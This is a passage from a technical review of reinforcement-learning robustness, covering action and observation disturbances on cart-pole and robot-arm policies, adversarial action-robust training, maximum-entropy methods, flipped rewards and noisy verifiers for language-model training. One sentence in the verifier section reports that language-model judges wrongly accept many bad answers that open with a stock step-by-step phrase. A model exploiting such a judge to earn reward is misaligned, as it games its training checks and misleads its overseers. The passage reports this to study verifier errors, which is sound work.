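Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC, with two robust ones, RARL and RAP, under action disturbance. They used safe-control-gym, an open-source benchmark for robot control, and a version of CartPole in which the agent chooses a force of any strength instead of just left or right. RARL trains the agent against an opponent that tries to disrupt it, while RAP draws from several such opponents. After training, the researchers froze the policies and disturbed either the force on the cart, the observations, or the physics (with a tap on the top of the pole).

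They concluded that agents withstand disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics, and much of the evidence supports this. White noise on the actions lowered all four algorithms' scores only slightly, while noise on the dynamics lowered them steadily. PPO kept a nearly perfect score when a constant force of up to 5 newtons pushed the cart from two steps into the episode onward. Disturbances that rose and fell in waves soon brought scores close to zero when applied to observations, but did much less harm when applied to actions.

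Short jolts gave a different result. A two-step jolt to the action could make the agents drop the pole, while an equally short jolt to the observations had little effect, even when it was very large.

A plausible explanation is that the next observation is still accurate after a corrupted action, so the agent can see that the pole has moved too far and push it back. A wave in the observations repeatedly misleads the agent into correcting errors that don't exist. With a two-step jolt, corrupting the actions does more harm than corrupting the observations. A false reading disappears before it has caused much movement, but a violent push can tip the pole too far for any later action to save it.

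The ranking of the three places is less certain than the results for each one. The action disturbance is a force in newtons, while the observation disturbance is in metres, radians and speeds, so there is no obvious way to match their sizes. Even two forces of the same size aren't equivalent, because a tap at the top of the pole has more leverage than a push on the cart. The score is also rather lenient, because it averages the quality of control over only the steps the episode lasted, so an agent that fails early isn't penalised for the steps it missed. All tests also began from one starting state, which can miss the kind of rare failure that fuzzers find.

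The adversarial methods had no consistent advantage over PPO. RAP performed best under white noise on the actions, PPO performed best under steady pushes and waves, and RAP performed worst of the four under jolts. In further tests, including some on a simulated quadrotor drone, RARL and RAP tended to beat PPO only against the type of disturbance their opponents had used in training.

Domain randomisation, which trains an agent on many versions of the task with different physical parameters, did better on the cart-pole. With noise on both observations and actions, ordinary PPO had an average error of 2.53, compared with 0.35 to 0.63 for PPO with domain randomisation. Ordinary PPO's error had a standard deviation of 5.96, so a few very bad results probably raised its average. On the drone, domain randomisation had no obvious advantage. The finding that robust methods offer no clear benefit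 therefore fits the adversarial methods better than domain randomisation, at least on the cart-pole, which is the easier task.

Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP with white noise. Adding noise to the actions brought no obvious improvement, and agents trained without noise usually did best even in noisy tests. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, agents trained with the noise lost less performance than agents that encountered it only after training. This may be because balancing consists of correcting small errors, which an agent practises even without added noise, whereas an agent learning to run can settle into a fast gait that works only when its legs move as commanded.

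### Robot arms that learn from demonstrations

Some researchers have recently concluded the opposite, that actions are the most fragile part of the loop. Guo and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. These models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so comparing them directly with PPO on a cart-pole can mislead.

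The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1. A policy called π0 succeeded in 96.0% of undisturbed attempts, but small errors in its actions were enough to make it fail often:

| Disturbance of the action | Success rate of π0 |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise of up to ±0.04 | 63.5% |
| Components set to an extreme value with probability 0.05 | 52.7% |
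| Spikes of size 1 with probability 0.05 | 51.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.4% |
| Constant offset of 0.03 | 23.0% |

On average, π0 succeeded 44.5% of the time with disturbed actions, 62.6% with disturbed images, 74.8% with a disturbed environment and 80.9% with reworded instructions.

The constant offset did more damage than uniform noise, although the noise could be larger at any single step. Random errors partly cancel, while an offset accumulates. If nothing corrected them, an offset of 0.03 would add up to 3 over 100 steps, while the uniform noise would typically add up to about 0.23. The mean noise level therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a badly calibrated joint.

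The stated size of the Gaussian noise is doubtful. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.3, at which π0 reportedly still succeeded 31.4% of the time, but in a separate test π0 failed completely once the noise on its actions reached 0.1. The 0.3 may be a misprint for 0.03, which would fit the other results.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ranked the channels differently. They tested seven vision-language-action models, again on LIBERO, with 22 disturbances at three strengths each. When actions were disturbed, the models kept an average of 60.8% of their undisturbed success rate. They kept less when language (56.4%), vision (55.4%) or proprioception, the robot's sense of its own position (54.0%), was disturbed, and more when the environment was disturbed (73.8%).

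The two groups disagree partly because they put different faults in the "action" category. Guo and colleagues included offsets, spikes and extreme values, but no delays. Chen and colleagues included noise, delays and dropped commands, in which the robot receives a zero instead of the chosen action. Their policies retained 70.2% of their success with dropped commands but only 47.7% with delays. Had Chen and colleagues tested delay alone, actions would have been the most fragile of the five categories. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found such policies most vulnerable to changes in camera viewpoint and in the robot's starting position, but its categories don't include altered actions.

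The length of the delay matters too. The success rate of the strongest policy, π0.5, fell from 97.0% without any disturbance to 72.5% with a one-step delay, 63.5% with a three-step delay and 35.0% with a five-step delay. Dropping 5%, 10% or 20% of its commands reduced the rate to 73.5%, 76.5% and 72.5% respectively. After a dropped command, the next one can still arrive on time and suit the arm's current position, whereas under a five-step delay every command was chosen for a position the arm has already left.

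For plain noise, however, neither type nor stated size explains the conflicting results. π0 failed entirely at a noise level of 0.1, while π0.5 still succeeded 68.5% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.1. π0.5 is a newer policy, which may explain part of the gap. The two research groups may also have added the noise at different points, before or after software converts the network's output into a robot command.

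Another reason to doubt the ranking by Chen and colleagues is that even their mildest disturbances greatly reduced success. Compressing the camera images very slightly, at a JPEG quality of 90, cut the success rate of π0.5 from 97.0% to 74.5%. Adding one irrelevant object to the scene cut it to 75.5%, yet adding five cut it only to 93.0%. Something other than the named disturbances may have lowered success in many of the disturbed runs. If so, a drop to 73% under mild action noise may have little to do with the noise.

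The size of the conflict with the cart-pole results still needs explaining, and the way these policies learn may be part of it. Guo and colleagues point to a result from the theory of learning from fixed data. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of a task of length $T$, and each mistake takes it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it may go on making mistakes until the end. The expected number of bad steps can then be as high as

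$$\varepsilon\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With 200 steps and a mistake probability of 0.001, this is about 20. If the policy recovers at the step after each mistake, the expected number is only $\varepsilon T$, or 0.2. An agent that learns by trial and error practices recovering from its mistakes during training, whereas demonstrations seldom show a recovery. But the figure of 20 is an upper limit, and a policy that imitates demonstrations may do much better.

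The robot also has less chance to recover because of how it executes its actions. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the policies worked in blocks of ten steps, and π0.5 completed each block before taking a new observation. An offset of 0.03 per step would add up to 0.3 before the policy could respond, while a cart-pole agent can respond at the next step. Grasping also requires more precision than balancing. When Guo and colleagues disturbed the motor calibration and serial connection of a real robot arm, policies without special training missed the bowl or knocked it over.

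Training method, block length and task all differ between the cart-pole agents and the robot arms, so these experiments can't show how much each contributes. Separating them would require training the same robot policy once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, then giving both versions the same faults.

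## Can an agent be trained to withstand corrupted actions?

RARL and RAP, the two robust algorithms in the cart-pole tests, train an agent against adversaries, but they had no consistent advantage over ordinary PPO. How well such training works depends partly on what the adversary is allowed to do. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two adversaries that can interfere only with the agent's actions.

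In their probabilistic version, the agent picks an action $a$ and the adversary picks $\bar{a}$. The environment executes $\bar{a}$ with probability $\alpha$ and $a$ otherwise. This is like random replacement, except that the replacement is the most harmful action available. In the noisy version, the environment executes a blend of the two at every step,

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a},$$

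so actions have to be continuous quantities such as forces. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic adversary to someone suddenly pushing a robot, and the noisy one to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight. In both versions, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return against the adversary $\bar{\pi}$ that harms it most:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\bar{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \tilde{a}_t)\Big].$$

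With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A bridge and a road

Suppose an agent first chooses between a bridge and a road, then takes one step along it. A straight step pays 10 on the bridge and 6 on the road. A sideways step pays −90 on the bridge, because the agent falls off, and 0 on the road. If a probabilistic adversary can take over the second step, the two routes are worth

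$$\text{bridge: } 10(1-\alpha) - 90\alpha = 10 - 100\alpha, \qquad \text{road: } 6(1-\alpha) = 6 - 6\alpha.$$

The bridge and the road are worth the same at $\alpha = 4/94$, or about 4.3%. The agent should take the bridge when $\alpha$ is lower and the road when it is higher. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the bridge is worth 0 and the road is worth 5.4.

An agent trained for the worst case can be too cautious for ordinary faults. If a faulty motor replaces the agent's action with one of four chosen at random, and only one of the four is a sideways step, the bridge remains the better choice until the probability of replacement reaches about 17%. An agent trained against an adversary that replaces 10% of its actions would take the road even below that threshold.

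The adversary might also take over the choice of route. It would then send the agent along the worse one, but it would do so with the same probability whichever route the agent had picked. The agent's best choice therefore stays the same. In general, if $Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing $a$ in state $s$ when both sides play optimally afterwards, the value of the state is

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b).$$

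The agent's and adversary's choices appear in separate terms, so the agent loses nothing by being predictable. A deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in a given state, is therefore good enough.

In the noisy version, the agent's and adversary's choices are combined into a single action, and a predictable agent can earn less reward. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-state task in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. With $\alpha = 0.2$, if the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1, the environment executes 0.6, and the reward is 0.36. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, and the adversary must act without knowing the result, the adversary's best choice is 0. The environment then executes 0.8 or −0.8, and the reward is 0.64 either way.

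### The faults an adversary can imitate

Every adversary policy turns the original environment into a slightly different one. In the probabilistic version, the set of possible dynamics consists of all mixtures

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s, a) + \alpha\,P^{\bar{\pi}}(s' \mid s),$$

where $P^{\bar{\pi}}$ gives the dynamics when the adversary acts alone. The rewards mix in the same way. The robust policy is the one that does best in the worst environment of this set. Earlier robust methods required the designer to specify a set of possible environments, such as a range of masses, whereas here the designer only chooses $\alpha$.

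The noisy version covers several of the faults described earlier. If the adversary always picks 0, the motor delivers a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the commanded force. If it always picks a nonzero constant $\bar{a}$, the force is also offset. The noisy version can also cover changes in mass. A cart on a level track that becomes 10% heavier accelerates as if the motor delivered 91% of its force, which an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ can reproduce.

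Neither version covers crossed wires, because the adversary would need $\alpha = 1$ to turn a full push to the right into a full push to the left every time, and that leaves the agent no control. An icy floor may not fit either, since there might not be a motor command that has the same effect as a slipping foot. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

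### Training in turns

For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that improves the agent and the adversary in turns:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and compute the agent's best policy against it. This is an ordinary MDP, because a fixed adversary is just part of the environment.
2. In each state, find the action that would now harm the agent most.
3. Shift the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards those actions.
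4. Repeat.

Tessler and colleagues prove that the value of the policies approaches that of the optimal robust policy. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, this factor is 0.99, so about 460 rounds are enough to remove 99% of the error. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.999, and it takes about 4,600 rounds to guarantee the same reduction. They expect smaller shifts to be less sensitive to errors in the calculation, but they don't prove it.

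The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculations. The version for robots adapts the algorithm to DDPG, a method with two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of actions, and the actor learns to output the action that the critic rates highest. The adapted version adds a third network, the adversary, which learns to output the action that the critic rates lowest. The environment executes a mixture of the actor's and the adversary's actions, and the actor usually receives several updates for each update of the adversary. This version has no convergence guarantee. The noisy adversary poses a further problem, because the best policy may have to be random, while the actor and the adversary are both deterministic.

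Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, using five seeds per setting and test masses the agent had not seen in training. The probabilistic method worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy method showed no clear pattern, and small changes to its settings could greatly affect its performance. They then applied the chosen settings to other robots, with different masses or with random actions replacing some of the agent's. Both methods beat ordinary DDPG in most tasks. The probabilistic method did worse than DDPG at balancing an inverted pendulum, perhaps because an adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$ is too strong for such a delicate task.

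More surprisingly, both methods also beat DDPG in most tasks when nothing disturbed the robot. They could not have done so if DDPG had found the best policy for those conditions. An agent that knows the bridge is safe earns 10, and robust training can't improve on that. The gain must therefore come from better learning, for example because the adversary pushes the agent into situations it would not otherwise encounter.

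A further experiment by Tessler and colleagues partly supports this explanation. They kept the robust learning rule but collected the data without the adversary's interference. The probabilistic method lost its advantage, so it needed the interference to learn well. The noisy method kept most of its gain, which suggests that its learning rule acts as regularisation, a constraint that keeps the policy from fitting its training data too closely.

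In theory, the order of optimisation makes no difference in the probabilistic version, but performance fell in experiments that gave the adversary more updates than the actor. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the actor received fewer updates in the same number of training steps.

### A guarantee from limited data

Computing the agent's best policy exactly requires knowing the environment's dynamics. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents ARRLC, an algorithm that instead learns a policy from experience and attaches a certificate to it. ARRLC applies to tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

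ARRLC keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each action's value in each state. The gap between them is wide for actions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as it collects more data. The agent picks the action with the highest upper estimate, while the simulated adversary, which takes over with probability $\rho$, picks the one with the lowest lower estimate. After every episode, the algorithm updates its model of the environment and recalculates both estimates.

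The certificate is the interval between the lower and upper estimates at the starting state. If it runs from 40 to 55, then with high probability the policy's expected return is at least 40 against any adversary that takes over with probability up to $\rho$, and no policy can guarantee more than 55. At the end, the algorithm outputs the policy with the narrowest interval. The certificate doesn't cover faults that occur with probability above $\rho$.

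For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed to come within a small error $\epsilon$ of the best robust value grows as

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm for ordinary MDPs can scale better than this, so robustness adds nothing to the rate. The absolute number can still be enormous. With 48 states, four actions, 100 steps and $\epsilon = 1$, the expression equals 192 million episodes. A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, which doesn't build a model of the environment, has a bound with $H^5$ in place of $H^3$, or 10,000 times as many episodes in this example.

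One of their two tests was Cliff Walking, a grid of 4 by 12 squares that resembles the bridge and the road. The start and goal are in the bottom corners, with a cliff between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge. If an adversary pushes the agent downwards with probability 0.2, an agent on this route gets past the ten dangerous squares only about 11% of the time. A route one row higher takes two more moves, but a single push moves the agent only as far as the edge.

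Liu and colleagues trained with $\rho = 0.2$ and tested the policies against random replacements and a fixed downward push. They ran similar tests on an inverted pendulum, where the fixed adversary applied a force of 0.5 newtons to the left. Overall, ARRLC earned much higher returns than a similar algorithm without the adversary. It also learned faster than an earlier robust method that had no such guarantee.

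### How strong should the adversary be?

A designer often doesn't know how likely or severe the faults will be. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, studied what happens when the designer's guess is too high or too low. They trained agents against a strong version of the noisy adversary ($\alpha = 0.2$) and a weak one ($\alpha = 0.01$). The strong adversary clearly lowered the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the training environment, while the weak one barely lowered it. When they changed the robots' masses, agents trained with the strong adversary usually kept a larger share of their performance.

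The A2P method changes the adversary's strength during training. It compares the current distance between the agent's action and the adversary's with a moving average of past distances. The formula increases the adversary's strength when the current distance is below the average and reduces it when the distance is above. The paper's text describes the opposite, a weaker attack when the two actions are close, but the formula seems more sensible. The adversary shifts the executed action by its strength times the distance, so raising the strength when the distance falls keeps the disturbance steadier.

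Liu, Kuang and Wang added A2P to SAC and tested it on four simulated robots, each in 121 environments with different combinations of mass and friction coefficients. A2P did better than both plain SAC and SAC with a fixed noisy adversary on all four robots, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. In the undisturbed environment, A2P came close to plain SAC in most tasks, while the fixed adversary lowered the return.

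They also attacked the agent's observations on Hopper, which A2P had not trained for. With the best setting of the moving average, the return fell from 3,043 to 2,621, so the agent retained 86%. They give no corresponding figure for plain SAC, so it's unclear how much of this resilience came from the adversary. The standard deviation under attack was about 800, so it's also uncertain which setting is best.

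### Computing the worst disturbance

Training an adversary network takes extra data, and the agent may learn to resist only a weak opponent if that network learns badly. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without the network. They allow any disturbance $\delta$ that changes each component of the action by at most $\epsilon$, and train a second critic to estimate the return if the worst such disturbance occurs at every future step. For a deterministic policy $\mu$, this critic should satisfy

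$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s', \mu(s') + \delta\big)\Big].$$

The minimum also applies at every later step, so the critic can account for a small push that does little harm now but leaves the robot exposed to the next one. To find the minimum, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate.

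The policy then learns from a weighted combination of this critic and an ordinary one. When the two critics would change the policy in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes from each change the part that works against the other, a technique called gradient surgery.

Nie and colleagues added their method to TD3, a successor of DDPG, and compared it with plain TD3, TD3 trained with random action noise, and the two adversarial methods of Tessler and colleagues. The strongest of their several attacks on the trained policies used a separate worst-case critic trained for each policy. Each cell below gives the undisturbed return, followed by the return under this attack. For the older adversarial methods, each number is the better of the two scores.

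| Task | TD3 | TD3 with noise | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The new method has the highest return in every row, but its protection against the strongest attack is uneven. On Ant, it retains 46% of its undisturbed return, compared with 13% for TD3. On HalfCheetah, it retains 27%, less than TD3's 30%, so its higher return under attack there comes from its higher undisturbed return. On Walker2d, its lead over training with plain noise is well within the reported error. All of the returns under attack may overestimate worst-case performance, because the search for $\delta$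 can miss the worst disturbance.

The advantage on Hopper was larger with PPO as the base algorithm. Under the strongest attack, the new method's return fell from 3,413 to 2,575, while ordinary PPO's fell from 3,180 to 1,473.

### Robustness through randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which SAC uses, may provide some robustness without an adversary. It rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, usually by adding a bonus of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each action. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) connects this bonus to the worst return over a set of altered environments.

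Their argument requires positive rewards. For an episode of $T$ steps, the logarithm of the average reward is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log \sum_t r_t \;\ge\; \log T + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log r_t.$$

The proof then subtracts the most that a change in the dynamics can cost, given a limit on the size of the change, and this worst case turns into an entropy term. The resulting expression is

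$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) - \log p(a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\Big] + \log T.$$

The second term in the sum is the usual bonus for random actions plus a similar bonus for unpredictable next states. Raising this expression raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the worst-case return.

The guarantee has restrictive conditions, including that the agent learn from the scaled logarithm of the reward instead of the reward itself. The proof's own measure of change determines which altered environments the guarantee covers, so a designer can't simply specify a fault rate of 10%. The result is also a lower bound, so raising it doesn't necessarily improve the actual worst case.

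The bridge example shows how much the logarithm matters. With the raw payoffs and the usual entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, a maximum-entropy agent takes the bridge about 98% of the time. Stepping sideways there has such a low payoff that the agent almost never does it, so its own randomness doesn't make the bridge less attractive. Adding 91 to each final payoff, giving the first step a reward of 1, and training on half the logarithm of the rewards (since $T = 2$) meets the conditions. The agent then takes the road about 64% of the time.

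*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a result in the other direction, for uncertain rewards. For any set of possible reward functions, there is a single reward with which maximum-entropy training produces an optimal robust policy. The construction sets this reward to $\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy, so using it requires solving the robust problem first, as the paper acknowledges.

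In the tests with altered mass and friction, adding the adaptive adversary made SAC more robust than its entropy bonus alone did.

### The price of robustness and its reach

An agent that takes the road when the bridge is safe earns 6 instead of 10. In practice, training can hide this loss because neither the ordinary agent nor the robust one finds its best policy. Tessler and colleagues found that their methods usually improved the undisturbed return, but when Nie and colleagues re-ran those methods, they scored 87% below TD3 on Ant and 85% below it on HalfCheetah. If the re-run kept DDPG as the base algorithm, part of the gap is due to DDPG. But SAC also had a lower return on some tasks with the fixed adversary than without it. An adversary probably helps most when ordinary training explores poorly and can do more harm when ordinary training already works well.

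The higher undisturbed returns of Nie and colleagues don't show that an agent can become robust without losing performance, either. Without gradient surgery, their method scored 5,587 on Ant and 3,073 on Hopper, close to plain TD3. They also tuned the disturbance limit and the weight of the two critics for each task, which may account for some of the gain. Still, giving the ordinary critic about half the weight is a sensible way to limit the loss, since the policy never trains for the worst case alone.

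Robustness carries over to some disturbances absent from training. Agents trained only against altered actions performed better with new masses and friction coefficients, which often have a similar effect to a weaker or stronger motor. The robustness of RARL and RAP carried over less well in the cart-pole and drone tests.

The main experiments with these action-robust methods leave out delay, which seriously damaged the robot-arm policies. A weak adversary like the one used here can imitate a delay only when successive commands are nearly the same. For a robot that has to change direction quickly, training with the delay itself would be safer.

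## What does a flipped reward do to an agent that is learning?

A corrupted action changes the outcome, but the agent still receives the correct reward for that outcome. If the reward has the wrong sign, a learning agent adjusts its policy in the wrong direction, while a frozen policy does not change. The harm depends mostly on how often the sign is wrong and whether the errors are random.

### Random flips

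Suppose that every true reward $r$ is either +1 or −1, and that each reported reward $\tilde{r}$ has the wrong sign with probability $e$, the flip rate. The average report is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r] = (1-e)\,r + e\,(-r) = (1-2e)\,r.$$

If the reward's sign is flipped less than half the time, the average reward the agent observes is weaker but still has the right sign. At exactly half, the average is zero whatever the agent does, so it has nothing to learn from. Above half, the average reward has the wrong sign.

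The factor $1-2e$ is the same for every reward, so it also multiplies every policy's expected return. At $e = 0.3$, a policy with a true return of 100 has an average reported return of 40, and one with a true return of 50 has an average of 20, so the better policy still has the higher average. At $e = 0.7$, the averages are −40 and −20, and a learning algorithm that works properly will choose the worse policy.

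Even when the sign of the reward is right on average, flips mean the agent needs more data. Take two actions that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, where success earns +1 and failure −1. A flip rate of 0.3 reduces the gap between their average rewards from 0.4 to 0.16. Each observed reward is still +1 or −1, so the rewards vary about as much as before. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so telling the two actions apart with the same confidence takes about $(0.4/0.16)^2 = 6.25$ times as many samples. At a flip rate of 0.45, it takes about 100 times as many.

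Flipping the sign of every reward loses no information, because a designer who knows about the error can multiply them all by −1. The same correction turns a flip rate of 0.9 into one of 0.1, so the two rates are equally informative.

### Unequal flip rates

Let $e_+$ be the probability that a true +1 arrives as −1, and $e_-$ the probability that a true −1 arrives as +1. The average report becomes

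$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r] = (1-e_+-e_-)\,r + (e_- - e_+).$$

The first term works as before and has the correct sign as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. The second term is a constant that the agent receives at every step. If all episodes have the same length, it adds the same amount to every policy's return, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the agent can influence episode length, the constant can change which policy looks best.

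Suppose a robot can finish a task in three steps that each earn +1, or wander about for 20 steps and collect as many −1s as +1s. The true returns are 3 and 0. If the reward sensor turns 30% of the −1s into +1s and makes no other errors, the factor is 0.7 and the constant is +0.3. The average reported returns are

$$\text{finish: } 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 3 = 3, \qquad \text{wander: } 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 20 = 6.$$

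The robot learns to wander, even though a +1 is still more likely after a good step than after a bad one.

The opposite error makes the agent end episodes too soon. If 30% of the +1s arrive as −1s, the constant is −0.3. A 20-step episode with a true return of 4 then has an average reported return of −3.2, while an episode that ends after a single +1 averages 0.4. Discounting reduces the effect of the constant on late steps but doesn't remove it.

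In CartPole, every true reward is +1, so the only flip rate that matters is $e_+$, the probability that a +1 is flipped to −1. At a flip rate of 0.3, each step is worth 0.4 on average, so the agent still gains by balancing the pole. At 0.7, each step is worth −0.4 on average, so the agent does best to drop the pole and end the episode.

### Correcting the reward

If the two flip rates are known, one can solve the equation above for the true reward. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, train the agent on the resulting corrected reward, which for rewards of ±1 is

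$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - (e_- - e_+)}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

When both flip rates are 0.3, a reported +1 becomes +2.5 and a reported −1 becomes −2.5. If the true reward is +1, the corrected reward averages $0.7 \times 2.5 - 0.3 \times 2.5 = 1$. The correction removes the constant, and it reverses the sign when the rates add up to more than 1.

The correction can't restore the lost information. In this example, it raises the variance of the reward from 0.84 to 5.25, and the variance grows without limit as the sum of the two flip rates approaches 1. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state, still finds the optimal policy with corrected rewards. Their bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, which is 6.25 when both rates are 0.3, the same factor as the increase in variance. For rewards with more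 than two levels, they replace the two flip rates with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of observing each level given the true level.

The CartPole results fit the arithmetic well. With an error rate of 70%, a DQN agent averaged 17 steps out of a possible 200, and a variant called DDQN averaged 12. These agents had not learned to balance the pole, and may have learned to drop it. With corrected rewards, the same algorithms averaged 186 and 195.

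The correction also helped on Atari games, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues trained PPO on five games and report that, at an error rate of 30%, the correction improved scores by 80.8% even when the algorithm had to estimate the error rates itself. That figure compares the total scores across all five games, which rose from 5,577 to 10,080. Carnival accounts for about 70% of the increase. The score fell from 409 to 262 in Seaquest and hardly changed in Phoenix.

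Estimating the error rates is the weakest step. The algorithm collects repeated reports for the same state and action, takes the most common one as the true reward, and counts how often the others differ. This requires the true reward to be the same every time and most reports to be right. At a flip rate of 70%, most reports have the wrong sign. Yet Wang and colleagues report that DQN with estimated error rates averaged 189 steps in CartPole at that flip rate. A majority vote can't explain this result, so something else must have helped the estimate.

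*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Its model also covers disturbances that change which policy is optimal.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Reward errors are now a practical concern in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a maths or programming problem, and a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, for example because the tests miss a bug in the model's code. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects, such as 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

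*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that both errors are common. In one maths dataset, over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language models used as judges wrongly accepted 35% to 66.8% of bad answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Because the 38% is a share of rejected answers, the checker's false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers it rejects, can be much lower. If a checker accepts 300 correct answers and rejects 100 answers, 38 of them correct, it has rejected 38 of 338 correct answers, or about 11%.

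Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how many such errors training can tolerate. Their answer depends on a single number,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true-positive rate) and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). This equals 1 minus the two error rates, so it is the factor $1-e_+-e_-$ under another name. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers sounds good, but if it also accepts 90% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0 and training has nothing to go on.

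Their analysis concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm for language models. GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. An update makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

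Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a particular problem. Rad and colleagues show that, on average, right answers score higher than wrong ones by $J/\sigma$ after the third step, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, $p$ then changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over.

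To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python code, and added artificial errors to the verifier. Accuracy on problems kept out of training rose when $J$ was above roughly 0 and fell when it was below.

The equation also predicts that, as long as $J$ stays above 0, noise only slows learning, and the model eventually becomes as accurate as one trained with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long at $J = 0.5$. The earlier calculation gives a fourfold increase in samples for the same factor. The equation gives a smaller increase because it follows the average update and leaves out the randomness that comes from sampling a limited number of answers.

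The estimate of twice as long is also too low for the last few errors. By the paper's formulas, $p$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier, where $t$ is training time, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if the verifier rejects some right answers. With 20% false negatives and 10% false positives, reaching an error rate of 1% takes about three times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reaching 0.1% takes about nine times as long. The paper's experiment went through its training data only twice, so it can confirm the direction of learning but not the final accuracy.

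The prediction also requires that the model sometimes answer the problem correctly. If it never does, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce, and $p$ stays at 1 however good the verifier is.

### Why the simple correction cancels out

For rewards of 0 and 1, the correction of Wang and colleagues becomes

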